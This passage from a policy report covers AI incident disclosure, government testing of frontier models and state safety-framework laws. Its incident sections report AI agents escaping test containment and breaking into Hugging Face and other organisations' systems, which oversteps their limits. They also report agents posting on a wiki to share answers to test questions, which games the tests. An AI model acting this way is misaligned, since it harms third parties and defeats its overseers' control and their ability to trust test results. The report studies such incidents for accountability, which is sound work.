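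The administration finished the framework on time in early August but declined to publish it. The order requires the benchmark to be secret, but not the framework. An official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people who attended briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. A mixed group of officials reviews the models, which have to stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for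 release rather than early versions.

Excluding open models is odd if the aim is to find dangerous hacking abilities, because nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public. A review before release would therefore be more valuable for an open model than for a closed one, which its developer can still restrict or withdraw. Nolan notes that some of the models that most worry US officials are open ones from Chinese companies. Those companies would probably have ignored a voluntary American scheme, but American developers of open models might have taken part.

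At least part of the scheme is operating. The White House launched the order's clearinghouse in mid-July, about two weeks after its deadline. Companies and agencies use it to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported in June that Meta had not joined the government's voluntary testing. Meta did attend the August meeting, where, according to Nolan, the companies accepted the new framework.

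There is less evidence that companies have submitted models under the framework. In August, ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026) reported that Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said the agency wanted "access to all the models" and was in talks with developers. In the article, he did not say whether the voluntary process was fully running or whether anyone had used it. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company submitted Astra for review. The government does not have to publish review results or disclose who took part, so the public depends on companies to disclose their own participation. That month, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* found widespread uncertainty about how a company becomes a trusted partner.

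There is good reason to keep the tests secret. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026), Hickok acknowledges that publishing them could help adversaries work out which attacks the government can detect. A developer could also train a model to score just below a known threshold. But Hickok objects that the order doesn't even require an unclassified summary for Congress. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Liu points out that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes.

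De Mooy suggests a compromise based on export controls. For decades, the US government published the encryption strengths and computer speeds that triggered a review but kept its assessment methods classified. It could do the same for AI by publishing a simple screen, based on computing power or general ability, and keeping the hacking tests secret. A smaller developer would then at least know whether to expect the NSA to contact it. The screen would have to change often, because a threshold that covered only the most capable models in June could cover dozens a year later.

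### The duty to report that ended in January 2025

For a little over a year, the largest developers in the United States had to report to the government by law. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies had to describe their current and planned training, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and how the models performed in safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

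President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Commerce Department had proposed detailed rules for regular reporting four months earlier but never finished them, so it's hard to say how well the duty would have worked. The duty might have covered few models at first, since CSIS could count only three above that threshold even in May 2026.

Biden's order required companies to report unreleased test results, security arrangements and training plans, but did not require them to hand over a model. Trump's order invites companies to give the government a model shortly before its release, but its provisions on frontier models don't mention training plans or the security of the company's own systems. Neither order gave officials a new power to block a release.

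Compulsory reporting also changes what an official can infer when a company reports nothing. Under a voluntary scheme, the company may have found nothing, or it may have withheld what it found. Under a duty to report, the company has either breached that duty or has no covered model, and the official can ask which.

Voluntary arrangements have their own advantages. An evaluator with access to a model can look for dangers that nobody thought to put on a reporting form, and a company that helped design the tests is more likely to explain its system. The United States briefly had both voluntary agreements and a duty to report, from August 2024 until the revocation. The institute's first agreements supplemented that duty, but later ones have had to replace it at the federal level.

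### The cryptography disclosure

The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found were unreleased test results that a government could act on. The public heard about them in stages. On 3 December, the day after the NSA's warning, officials and the AI companies met at the White House. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they repeated the government's view that the discoveries did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". The companies did not describe their own part until two days later.

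It made sense to tell the government about the weaknesses first. OpenAI explains in its version of the joint statement that they lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. No single company could repair them, so the usual practice of telling a software maker about a flaw, waiting for a repair, and then publishing would not have worked. A government is also better placed than an AI company to tell everyone affected to switch.

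The companies have changed their own plans in line with their warning. Both had expected to finish moving their systems to the newer standards several years from now. They now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, with the most critical systems moved earlier. A hurried move is expensive and disruptive, so the new schedule is better evidence that they take the weaknesses seriously than the wording of the statement.

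Withholding the methods makes an attack harder, but it also prevents independent cryptographers from checking how serious the problem is. The public has to rely on the companies and the government, which both have other interests. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American networks, so it could in principle gain from keeping a weakness secret, though in this case it called for a faster switch. Secrecy also may not last long, because the companies argue that other laboratories could make similar discoveries. They give the same reason for continuing the research.

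This disclosure was unusually easy for the companies to make. The fault was in other people's systems, the discovery advertised how capable the companies' models were, and they needed the government's help to get everyone else to act. A company that finds a serious fault in its own model, or learns that someone has stolen the weights, has much less to gain from telling anyone. The case shows that two fierce competitors can make a prompt and careful report without a law requiring it, but it is weak evidence that they would report information that embarrassed them.

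### Warnings between companies and between countries

AI companies share some information with rivals instead of governments. The Frontier Model Forum, which several leading developers set up in 2023, announced an agreement in March 2025 under which members share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. If one company discovers a new way around safeguards, the others can protect their models within days. But rivals don't have government powers, such as ordering a hospital to update its computers, and regulators don't automatically receive what Forum members share.

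The Forum's role is growing. TNOnline's *EUA* (2026), a Brazilian article on the 3 December meeting, reports that the signatories of the White House accord agreed to coordinate their work through the Forum. Each also agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. Two of the six signatories, xAI and Nvidia, were not among the members that Wang and colleagues counted at the end of 2024, so the Forum may have to work with companies outside its original membership.

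Companies can also test each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI tested two of Anthropic's models and Anthropic tested four of OpenAI's. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports weaknesses in both companies' models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 offered little resistance to requests for help with terrorist attacks and biological weapons, but that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's own models. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models were more vulnerable to some attacks on their safeguards, and that they refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in tests of whether they make up facts.

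Each company had a reason to look hard for faults in the other's models, and both published their findings, so governments could read them too. Anthropic admitted that its set-up might have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, which is a weakness of having a rival as an examiner. The exercise also covered models that customers could already use. Letting a competitor test an unreleased model would reveal much more about a company's upcoming products.

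Governments have also begun promising to warn each other. On 9 November 2026, President Macron of France gathered about 50 leaders, company executives and researchers, in Paris and online, and announced a declaration on AI safety and security. According to Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026), the leaders of France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Google, Meta and xAI were not on the list.

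The signatories promised to improve early warnings and to share information about serious incidents. Arab 48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that these promises particularly concerned cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems, and that the signatories also committed to publishing non-sensitive test results. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French presidency's communiqué includes no timetable or penalties.

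The declaration has two gaps that may matter more than the lack of penalties. First, the United States and Britain, whose institutes have had some of the best access to frontier models, took part in the meeting but were not among the original signatories. The countries that promised to share warnings therefore mostly have less to share, unless the companies warn them directly. Second, Macron wrote of alerts "in the event of a serious incident", according to the translation of his post in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). The cryptographic weaknesses might not have counted as one, because the companies found them before anyone had reported an attack. Early warning would be far more useful if it covered dangerous discoveries as well as accidents.

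### Models that stay inside the company

Almost all of these arrangements are built around a model's release, but a model can do harm before then. It can attack outside systems while its developer is testing it, as OpenAI's agents did, or someone can steal it. It can also help its developer build a more capable successor, and officials may not learn how much it is speeding up the work.

Suppose a company uses a new model internally for four months before giving it to trusted partners, and shares it with the government for the full 30 days under Executive Order 14409. Officials then have access for only the last month of internal use. Encouraging companies to submit nearly finished models makes sense for judging a release, since evaluators test something close to what customers will get. But it's a poor way to learn about the risks of internal use, which begin earlier and may involve a version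 with fewer safeguards.

One reported term of the framework could help. Axios' sources said that employees would have limited access to a model during the review. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff, in which case the review would briefly restrict internal use too. The word might instead refer to government employees, which would fit the order's language about insider risk. The text is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell which reading is right.

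Governments do see some internal models. CAISI had evaluated unreleased ones by May 2026. The cryptography findings also came from unreleased models, but officials learned about those models' abilities from what the companies chose to report, not from testing the models themselves. California requires confidential summaries of companies' assessments of the risks from using models internally, but the summaries' reliability depends on the quality of those assessments. Some laws also require companies to report certain incidents.

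The published federal arrangements leave out several facts that would be especially useful to a government, including how many AI agents a company runs on its own research, how much the agents speed up that research, how often they exceed their permissions, and when the next large training run will begin. A developer might share these facts privately, but officials couldn't easily compare companies' accounts or notice if a company stopped providing one.

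The order's 30-day period depends on a planned release to partners, so a company that decided a model was too dangerous to release could keep using it internally without the period starting.

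## What does a company risk by telling a regulator what it knows?

A company that tells a regulator about a danger loses some control over what happens next. Officials may pass the information on, open an investigation or block a product, and the company usually can't predict which. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed serious failures that no law had clearly required them to report. By October regulators in Washington and Brussels had demanded documents from both companies.

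### The costs and the benefits

The most obvious risk is the loss of trade secrets. A useful report on a model's dangers often has to describe how the company trained and tested it, and a rival could learn a lot from that. Even if the agency tries to keep the report secret, someone may leak it or a hacker may steal it.

Anyone can also ask a US agency for its records. Federal law exempts trade secrets and confidential business information from these requests, but the agency decides what qualifies and a court may disagree. California gave AI companies firmer protection. S.B. 53, as published on the legal site Counsel Stack, exempts incident reports, assessments of the risks of internal use, and employees' reports from the state's public-records law. Officials can still send reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, though they must first "strongly consider" the risks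 to trade secrets and security.

A report can also become evidence in a lawsuit, because it shows that the company knew about a problem by a certain date. If a company reports a fault in March and the fault injures someone in June, the victim's lawyer can use the report to show that the company had three months to repair it. A company would face less legal risk if it wrote nothing down, but this would make the public less safe.

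Officials who learn of a risk may also want time to deal with it, as when the government asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. Companies that share information with each other have to worry about competition law. Warning a rival about an attack is unlikely to cause trouble, but if two companies exchange launch dates or agree to hold back their models, an enforcer could treat them as a cartel.

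In return, a company gets help that it can't easily buy. Government testers may know which attacks foreign states are trying, and can warn the company. Officials are also more likely to believe a company's good news if it has reported bad news before. When they write rules, they tend to consult the companies that talk to them. After its agents' misbehaviour became public, OpenAI was working with dozens of government agencies on how companies should report such cases, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

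A company that discloses what it knows bears nearly all of the downsides, but many of the benefits go to others. If a developer reports a new kind of attack, banks and rival developers can protect themselves without having to discover it themselves. We should therefore expect companies to withhold some information even when disclosing it would do more good than harm overall.

### Why silence can give a company away

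In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that companies will disclose what they know even if no law requires it. Suppose five companies have tested their safety and have scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 5 is the safest. Outsiders know the five scores but not which company has which. They can verify any score a company publishes, and they assume each silent company has the average score of all the silent ones.

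Suppose five companies have scores from 1 to 5, and each is numbered by its score. If none of them publishes its score, outsiders judge every company at the average, 3. Company 5 can do better by publishing. The average of the other four is then 2.5, so company 4 publishes too. That leaves an average of 2, so company 3 publishes. Companies 1 and 2 are then judged at 1.5, so company 2 publishes as well. Company 1 gains nothing by publishing, but outsiders can now infer its score from its silence.

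This works only if companies lose nothing by disclosing. Suppose a company that discloses loses 1 point, because of lawyers' fees or exposed secrets. Company 5 gets 4 by speaking, more than the 3 it would get if every company stayed silent. Company 4 gets 3, more than the 2.5 it would get by staying silent with companies 1, 2 and 3. But company 3 would get 2 whether it spoke or stayed silent with companies 1 and 2, so it has no reason to speak. In general, if a company loses c points by disclosing, it speaks only if its score is above 2c + 1.

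| Cost of disclosure | Companies that speak | Outsiders' judgement of each silent company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5, 4, 3 and 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 5, 4 and 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 5 and 4 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | None | 3 |

If disclosure has a cost of 1 point, outsiders can't tell company 1 from company 3, although company 1 is the one they most need to identify. Halving the cost leads company 3 to disclose, but the two worst companies still don't.

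Some companies will also stay silent if outsiders can't tell whether they have anything to disclose. Suppose the example included five more companies that haven't tested, and whose safety averages 3. Companies 1 and 2 could then hide among them, even if disclosure were free. Outsiders would judge each silent company's safety to be about 2.6, which is higher than companies 1 and 2 would get by telling the truth. AI developers are probably closer to this case, because outsiders rarely know what a company has looked for.

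A law that requires companies to publish their results would expose companies 1 and 2. But if a company published nothing, outsiders would then conclude only that it hadn't tested, and would judge it at 3. A company that tested could also expect 3 on average, but would have to pay for the tests, so it would be better off not testing. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) identifies the same problem in real laws: if a company must report only what its risk assessments find, and no law sets a minimum standard for them, it has a reason to skip them or do them badly. A law that requires disclosure therefore needs to require testing and monitoring too.

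The model also assumes that outsiders think worse of companies that stay silent. But Arnold and Llerena expect that while reporting remains voluntary, companies that volunteer information will draw more scrutiny than less cooperative ones.

### Three disclosures and a silence

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been measuring its models' hacking ability with some safeguards turned off. OpenAI noticed the activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public on 21 July, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). By 23 July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's top technology adviser, had been briefed, a White House official confirmed in Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI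 agent going rogue*.

Two days is fast, but OpenAI had less choice than this suggests. Hugging Face had announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI's security team found the activity separately, but OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had already stopped it and begun reconstructing it when the two companies made contact. If OpenAI had kept quiet, someone else might well have traced the attack to OpenAI.

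Anthropic had more choice about whether to disclose. After OpenAI's announcement, it searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests that should have had no internet access. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything, so the company could perhaps have kept the cases secret indefinitely.

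Meta disclosed similar cases around the same time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. One company's admission can lead others to disclose by showing them where to look, an effect the 1981 argument leaves out. OpenAI's announcement may also have made disclosure less embarrassing for the others. Anthropic used its post to point out how its cases differed from OpenAI's.

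OpenAI handled an earlier episode very differently. From 24 May, its agents made thousands of posts on a disused German wiki to coordinate their work and exchange answers to test questions. Visitors from OpenAI's network appeared on the site on 21 June, and the posts stopped the next day. OpenAI said nothing publicly until 5 September, the day after outside researchers published their findings.

| Episode | When it happened | When the company knew | When the public heard |
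| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic's three cases | April onwards | 24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI's agents on the wiki | 24 May–22 June | Apparently by 21 June | 4 September, from outsiders |

OpenAI said it had treated misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that nobody approved, mainly as a research topic for its publications, and the Hugging Face breach as a security incident, which had its own procedure for telling people. This explanation may well be honest, but it means that an internal label determined whether anyone outside heard about the wiki for eleven weeks. OpenAI promised a framework for disclosing such behaviour. By 25 September it had notified dozens of third parties about other activity by its models, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About 'Misaligned' AI Model Activity*.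 Governments ran some of the affected websites.

OpenAI's silence did it some damage once the incidents became public. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked why the company hadn't disclosed them and demanded a complete list of cases in which its agents had escaped containment. But this is poor evidence that staying silent is a bad strategy, because nobody can count the incidents that companies have successfully kept secret.

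The companies also chose how much to reveal. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI let METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face breach, but limited the investigation to 18 days of activity. The investigators also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards and response had been adequate, so their report couldn't establish what the company had known and when. Anthropic gave METR broader access, including to records from outside the period of its incidents and to employees, who could share confidential information.

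A company's first account may also understate its own failings. Anthropic's July post described its cases as closer to an operational failure than a failure of model alignment. The company later added that two alignment problems had contributed, including a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the correction, but a regulator that had relied on the first version would have misunderstood the causes until then.

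These disclosures were voluntary because the state laws mostly cover incidents that have already caused serious harm. Arnold and Llerena explain that California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a reportable incident. Three of its four categories require actual harm, and the fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought it unclear whether the Hugging Face breach qualified, but a California official told a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold". Governments would learn more if companies had to report surprising or dangerous behaviour, because officials could then hear about a problem before it injured anyone.

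### The investigations

The FTC began investigating AI companies during the summer. On 14 October it sent legal demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026) first reported the demands in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The agency also planned to make senior executives testify under oath. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had suggested a month earlier that developers should be liable if their agents' hacking tests hurt someone.

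The EU's AI Office judged the information OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent them formal requests for more, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The European Commission asked, among other things, whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January, though officially it was still assessing the companies' replies. The AI Act exempts some research, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. California's attorney general is also investigating the OpenAI breach.

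These events don't clearly show that regulators punished the companies for being honest. Neither company had been fined over the incidents by early December, and regulators should ask further questions after reading reports like these. OpenAI would probably have faced questions anyway, because Hugging Face had already made its breach public. Anthropic's case is better evidence that disclosure can bring scrutiny, because regulators might never have learned of its incidents if it hadn't looked for them and reported them.

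The greater danger is that other companies may be discouraged from searching their own records. A developer that had the same problem but never searched had nothing to report, so regulators had no disclosure to follow up. A general counsel who watched Anthropic spend a week on a search and then receive 50 pages of questions might reasonably advise against searching. Regulators could reduce this danger by asking every large developer the same questions, whether or not it had reported anything.

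OpenAI's leaders opposed California's first, more demanding bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The company now wants the state to strengthen its current law. But a company that has already disclosed its worst incident has less to lose from a reporting duty, and it gains if the duty also exposes its rivals' incidents.

### The export directive on Mythos and Fable

The consequence companies may fear most is government intervention, which Anthropic experienced in June. The company released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with added safeguards, on 9 June. It had told the government about the release several times beforehand and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

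Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. According to Axios, at least five other companies also contacted officials.

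The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. It then sent a letter requiring a government licence before any foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic, could use them. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it turned the models off for everyone.

So shared information did prompt the directive, but it came from Anthropic's competitors and partners. Whether it justified such a severe response is disputed. Anthropic argued that the weakness was narrow and that people could get the same results from other companies' models. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who saw Amazon's report, told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with the research. But according to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Amodei had refused to fix the problem and that the administration had acted reluctantly.

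One of Anthropic's own disclosures may also have contributed. The government had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that this damaged trust, and that the NSA was already pressing for export controls before Fable came out. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, warns that nearly all of the public record is secondhand and much of it comes from people with an interest in the outcome.

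If the Post is right, Anthropic's mistake was probably adding the organisations without asking first, rather than telling officials about them. Hiding the list would have been riskier, since any of the 50 could have revealed it. But the episode suggests that notifying the government of a release gives a company little protection, because officials who don't object in May can still object in June. It also gives developers a reason to restrict testing by partners, who may take what they find to the White House. Such restrictions would be bad, since Amazon's researchers had found a real weakness.

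The government lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to work with officials on future releases and to tell them about any malicious activity, according to the commerce secretary's letter, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

### How aviation made it safer to report mistakes

In December 1974 an airliner crashed into a mountain while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly survived. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

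The FAA set up a reporting programme the following year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. Pilots, controllers and mechanics now send them to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which removes identifying details, looks for patterns and sends out warnings.

A pilot who reports also gets limited immunity. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the licence if the violation was unintentional and didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualifications. The pilot must also have had no other violation in the previous five years, and must have sent the report within ten days of the violation or of learning about it. The FAA can't use the report itself as evidence, though it can prove the same facts in other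 ways.

An AI version would need a host that companies trust. CAISI has the expertise and can't block a release, but its reported informal link to a White House office might make companies wary. A legal barrier between the host and the rest of the government, with an exception for emergencies, would help.

It would also be hard to keep reports anonymous. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but there are only half a dozen leading AI developers, so readers could often guess which company a report described. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise their reports, which would help with common problems but much less with unusual ones. Taking reports from individual engineers, as aviation does from pilots, might work better, since the large developers employ thousands of them.

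### Legal protection for companies and employees

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects American companies from being sued for sharing signs of a cyberattack, if they do so in the prescribed way. It also exempts this sharing from competition law and public-records requests, and limits how regulators can use the information against the company. But the act covers only threats to computer systems and defences against them, so a report that a model had deceived its testers wouldn't clearly qualify.

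Congress also let the act expire at the end of September 2025, revived it six weeks later, and then extended it to 30 September 2026. Protection for anything shared after that date depends on another renewal. Companies are unlikely to make a habit of reporting under a law that needs renewing so often.

If a company decides to stay silent, the government may have to rely on its employees for information. S.B. 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The main limit is that the law protects only employees responsible for assessing or managing the most serious risks. An engineer on another team who found a problem might have to rely on general whistleblower law.

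Employees can reveal what a company's announcements leave out. Blumenthal's demand for a full list of incidents began with an OpenAI employee telling Time magazine that internally "related incidents have been happening for a while". In the five-company model, protecting employees also gives companies less reason to stay silent, because a company with a bad score can no longer be sure of hiding it.

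The strongest objection to giving companies immunity is that it can shield negligence. A developer could neglect containment, wait for an accident, and then file a report to escape the penalty. Aviation addresses much of this by excluding deliberate violations, accidents and repeat offenders from immunity. An AI scheme could also require a company to repair the fault, and could protect it only from regulators' penalties, so that anyone it had injured could still sue. But if Congress made the exceptions too broad, companies would again consult their lawyers before reporting anything.

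Aviation's rules would treat OpenAI's two episodes differently. The Hugging Face breach harmed another company, so it would probably count as an accident and get no immunity. The posts on the wiki were more like a near miss, and OpenAI could have qualified for protection by reporting them within ten days of finding out. If it knew by 21 June, the deadline would have been 1 July, ten days before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

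## How have companies' own safety policies become law?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In each state, the developer still decides most of what it commits to in the framework. Anthropic published one of the first such policies in September 2023, when no law required one. The practice became a legal duty in California a little over two years later.

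Lawmakers acknowledged that the idea of safety frameworks came from developers. In the opening findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), they wrote that the major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not every developer reported enough to protect the public. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the current version of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, repeats this finding almost word for word.

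### California's failed first attempt

An earlier California bill, S.B. 1047, would have left much less to the companies. According to CSIS, developers would have had to be able to shut down a model and its copies completely. The bill would also have placed duties on auditors and required operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and at least $100 million of computing to train, along with versions of those models modified using more than $10 million of further computing. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found it too burdensome at the time.

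Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller models might be just as dangerous. But S.B. 53, which he signed a year later, also covers only the largest models, and it reserves its main duties for developers with high revenues. The legislature dropped a clause that would have let the attorney general propose rules for smaller developers. So the objection does little to explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other. A likelier reason is that S.B. 53 required much less of the companies that had fought S.B. 1047.

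After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to design a policy for frontier models (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). In its June 2025 report, the group stressed transparency and suggested outside testing and whistleblower protections. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) found key elements of the report in S.B. 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

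The Code of Practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act came out in July 2025. Developers don't have to sign the code, but one that doesn't must show in another way that it meets the act's duties.

### How a company's promise becomes a legal duty

S.B. 53 lists ten topics that a framework must address. They include the test results that the company treats as signs of danger, the safeguards it applies in response, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using a model internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year. Whenever it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders took part in them. It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it generally has to describe what kind of information it removed and explain why.

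The statute requires the framework to describe how the company "approaches" each topic, but sets almost no minimum standard for those approaches. Suppose company A's framework promises that two outside teams will try to bypass a model's safeguards before every release, while company B's framework promises only to consider outside testing where appropriate. If each company releases a model after only one outside team has tested it, A has broken the law and could owe up to $1 million. B has complied, and would have complied without any outside testing as long as it had considered it.

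The arrangement has advantages for a legislature. Lawmakers don't have to know which tests are best, and a company can improve its tests without waiting for them to amend the statute. Developers above a certain size must now write a framework even if they never volunteered one. A company that ignores its own policy now risks a lawsuit from the attorney general, when before it risked only bad publicity.

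Smaller developers of frontier models have some duties too. They must report serious incidents, publish basic facts about each new model, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clause names only large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million), so it is unclear what would happen to a smaller one that ignored these duties.

### Why the laws look so similar

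Governor Kathy Hochul of New York began negotiations over the RAISE Act with a proposal that copied S.B. 53 nearly verbatim, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The state legislature had already passed a tougher bill. Hochul argued that the legislature's bill would impose broad duties without being specific enough, and signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) dates the resulting amendments to 27 March 2026.

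Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed S.B. 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It covers the same ten topics as the California and New York laws, in the same order.

CSIS attributes the wider similarity between American and European rules to "coevolution", in which companies, experts and lawmakers shaped one another's texts. It doubts that the EU simply exported its model. President Biden's 2023 order had already introduced the 10²⁶ threshold that most state bills adopted, and largely the same people then worked on several texts at once. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher, supported S.B. 1047 and then chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice-chair of another group and helped write the California experts' report. The same few companies commented on every proposal, and in 2025 Anthropic published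 a model framework that it recommended to legislators.

This account fits the transatlantic similarities well, since the texts differ but the participants overlap. The similarities within the United States have a simpler explanation, which is that New York and Illinois plainly copied long passages from California. It is harder to determine how much companies influenced the rules. CSIS cites Oxford researchers who found that companies' frameworks already matched much of the EU code, but this could mean either that the drafters borrowed from the companies or that the companies prepared for rules they expected.

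At least one company now openly encourages states to copy each other's laws. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, describes the company's strategy as "reverse federalism", meaning that states pass matching laws until they amount to a national standard. He supports published frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, but warns states against adding much else. OpenAI has an obvious interest in a common standard, because complying with one set of rules is cheaper than complying with several. A common standard could also help regulators, but any weakness in California's law would be repeated in every state that copies it.

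The table compares the four sets of rules. Secondary accounts differ on some details. CSIS, for example, gives Illinois's usual deadline for reporting an incident as 15 days, but the statute sets it at 72 hours.

| | California: S.B. 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: S.B. 315 | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties a year later | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
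| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with revenue over $500 million | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in the state | The same as California | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or that the AI Office designates; the code covers only those that sign |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if it threatens life or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same threats | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same threats | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
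| Outside checks | Optional, but the company must disclose how far it used them | Optional, with the same disclosure | Annual independent audit | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who handle severe risks | None in the act | The same as California | Protection under a separate EU directive |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

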